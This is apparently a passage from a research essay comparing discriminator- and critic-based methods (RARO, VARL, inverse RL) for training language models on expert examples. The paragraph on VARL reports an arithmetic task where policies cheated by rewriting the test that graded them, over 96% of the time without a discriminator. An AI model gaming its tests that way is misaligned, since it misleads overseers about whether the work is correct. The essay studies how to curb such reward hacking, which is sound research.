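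If the policy reaches 95% accuracy, then when only one of the two answers is correct, it is the expert's just 32% of the time (a probability of 0.045, against 0.095 for the policy's). The critic then gets more reward for naming the incorrect answer as the expert's, so training would reward the policy's mistakes. Declaring a tie gives the critic the most reward while the policy's accuracy is between about 88% and 92%, which delays this reversal only briefly. The policy can beat the expert on single questions, but an ideal critic would keep the policy's overall accuracy near the expert's.

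RARO's experiments never reached that point. Every expert answer in Countdown is correct, and every one in DeepMath is scored as correct, so no policy could have outscored the expert on either task. In poetry, the win rate was 25%, well below the 50% that would indicate equal quality.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Right in the Right Way* that the style of an edit is easier to learn from examples than its correctness. They trained a model to repair faulty programs, with human repairs as the positives. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the policy learned to make small edits like a person's, but its repairs were not correct any more often. Their discriminator scored one program at a time without written reasoning, and whole programs contain many clues about style. RARO's critic also failed on DeepMath without reasoning. A critic probably has to be able to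 work out whether an answer is correct before it can use correctness as a clue.

Another reply to the ceiling argument is that RARO never compares the policy's reasoning with the expert's, so the policy can reach answers in its own way. In one Countdown puzzle, the policy tried 19 combinations that failed before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24. The expert data contain no such searches. This freedom can make the policy more accurate, but the critic still judges its answers.

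Some policies have done better than their examples. TRAIL's robot arm outscored the people who demonstrated the task, and GAD's largest student was rated slightly above its teacher, by a margin too small to mean much. Damani and colleagues found a clearer case in an arithmetic task where the policy could cheat by rewriting the test that graded it. A language model wrote the positive examples and cheated in 10% of them. Their method, VARL, gives no reward if the output fails the test and the discriminator's score if it passes. The trained policy cheated about 1% of the time, compared with over 96% for policies trained on the test result without a discriminator.

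An ideal discriminator would have pushed the policy back toward 10% cheating. Once cheating was rarer in the policy's outputs than among the positives, it would have scored cheating at roughly 0.9 and honest solutions at about 0.5. The real discriminator evidently didn't follow the formula, which helped keep cheating below 10%.

In story writing, VARL multiplied the discriminator's score by a reward for beating a human story, as judged by a language model. This directly rewards the policy for surpassing its examples, but its win rate against human stories rose only from 2% to 22%.

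Another option is to change the labels. PU learning stops counting every policy output as bad, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further by using some as positives. If the policy's final answer agrees with the expert's, its reasoning counts as good. The negatives are reasoning that led to a different answer and expert solutions with deliberately added errors. Both classes then contain text by the policy and text by the expert, so the source no longer reveals the label. A policy that matches the expert gets full credit, but a correct answer still counts as bad where the expert is wrong.
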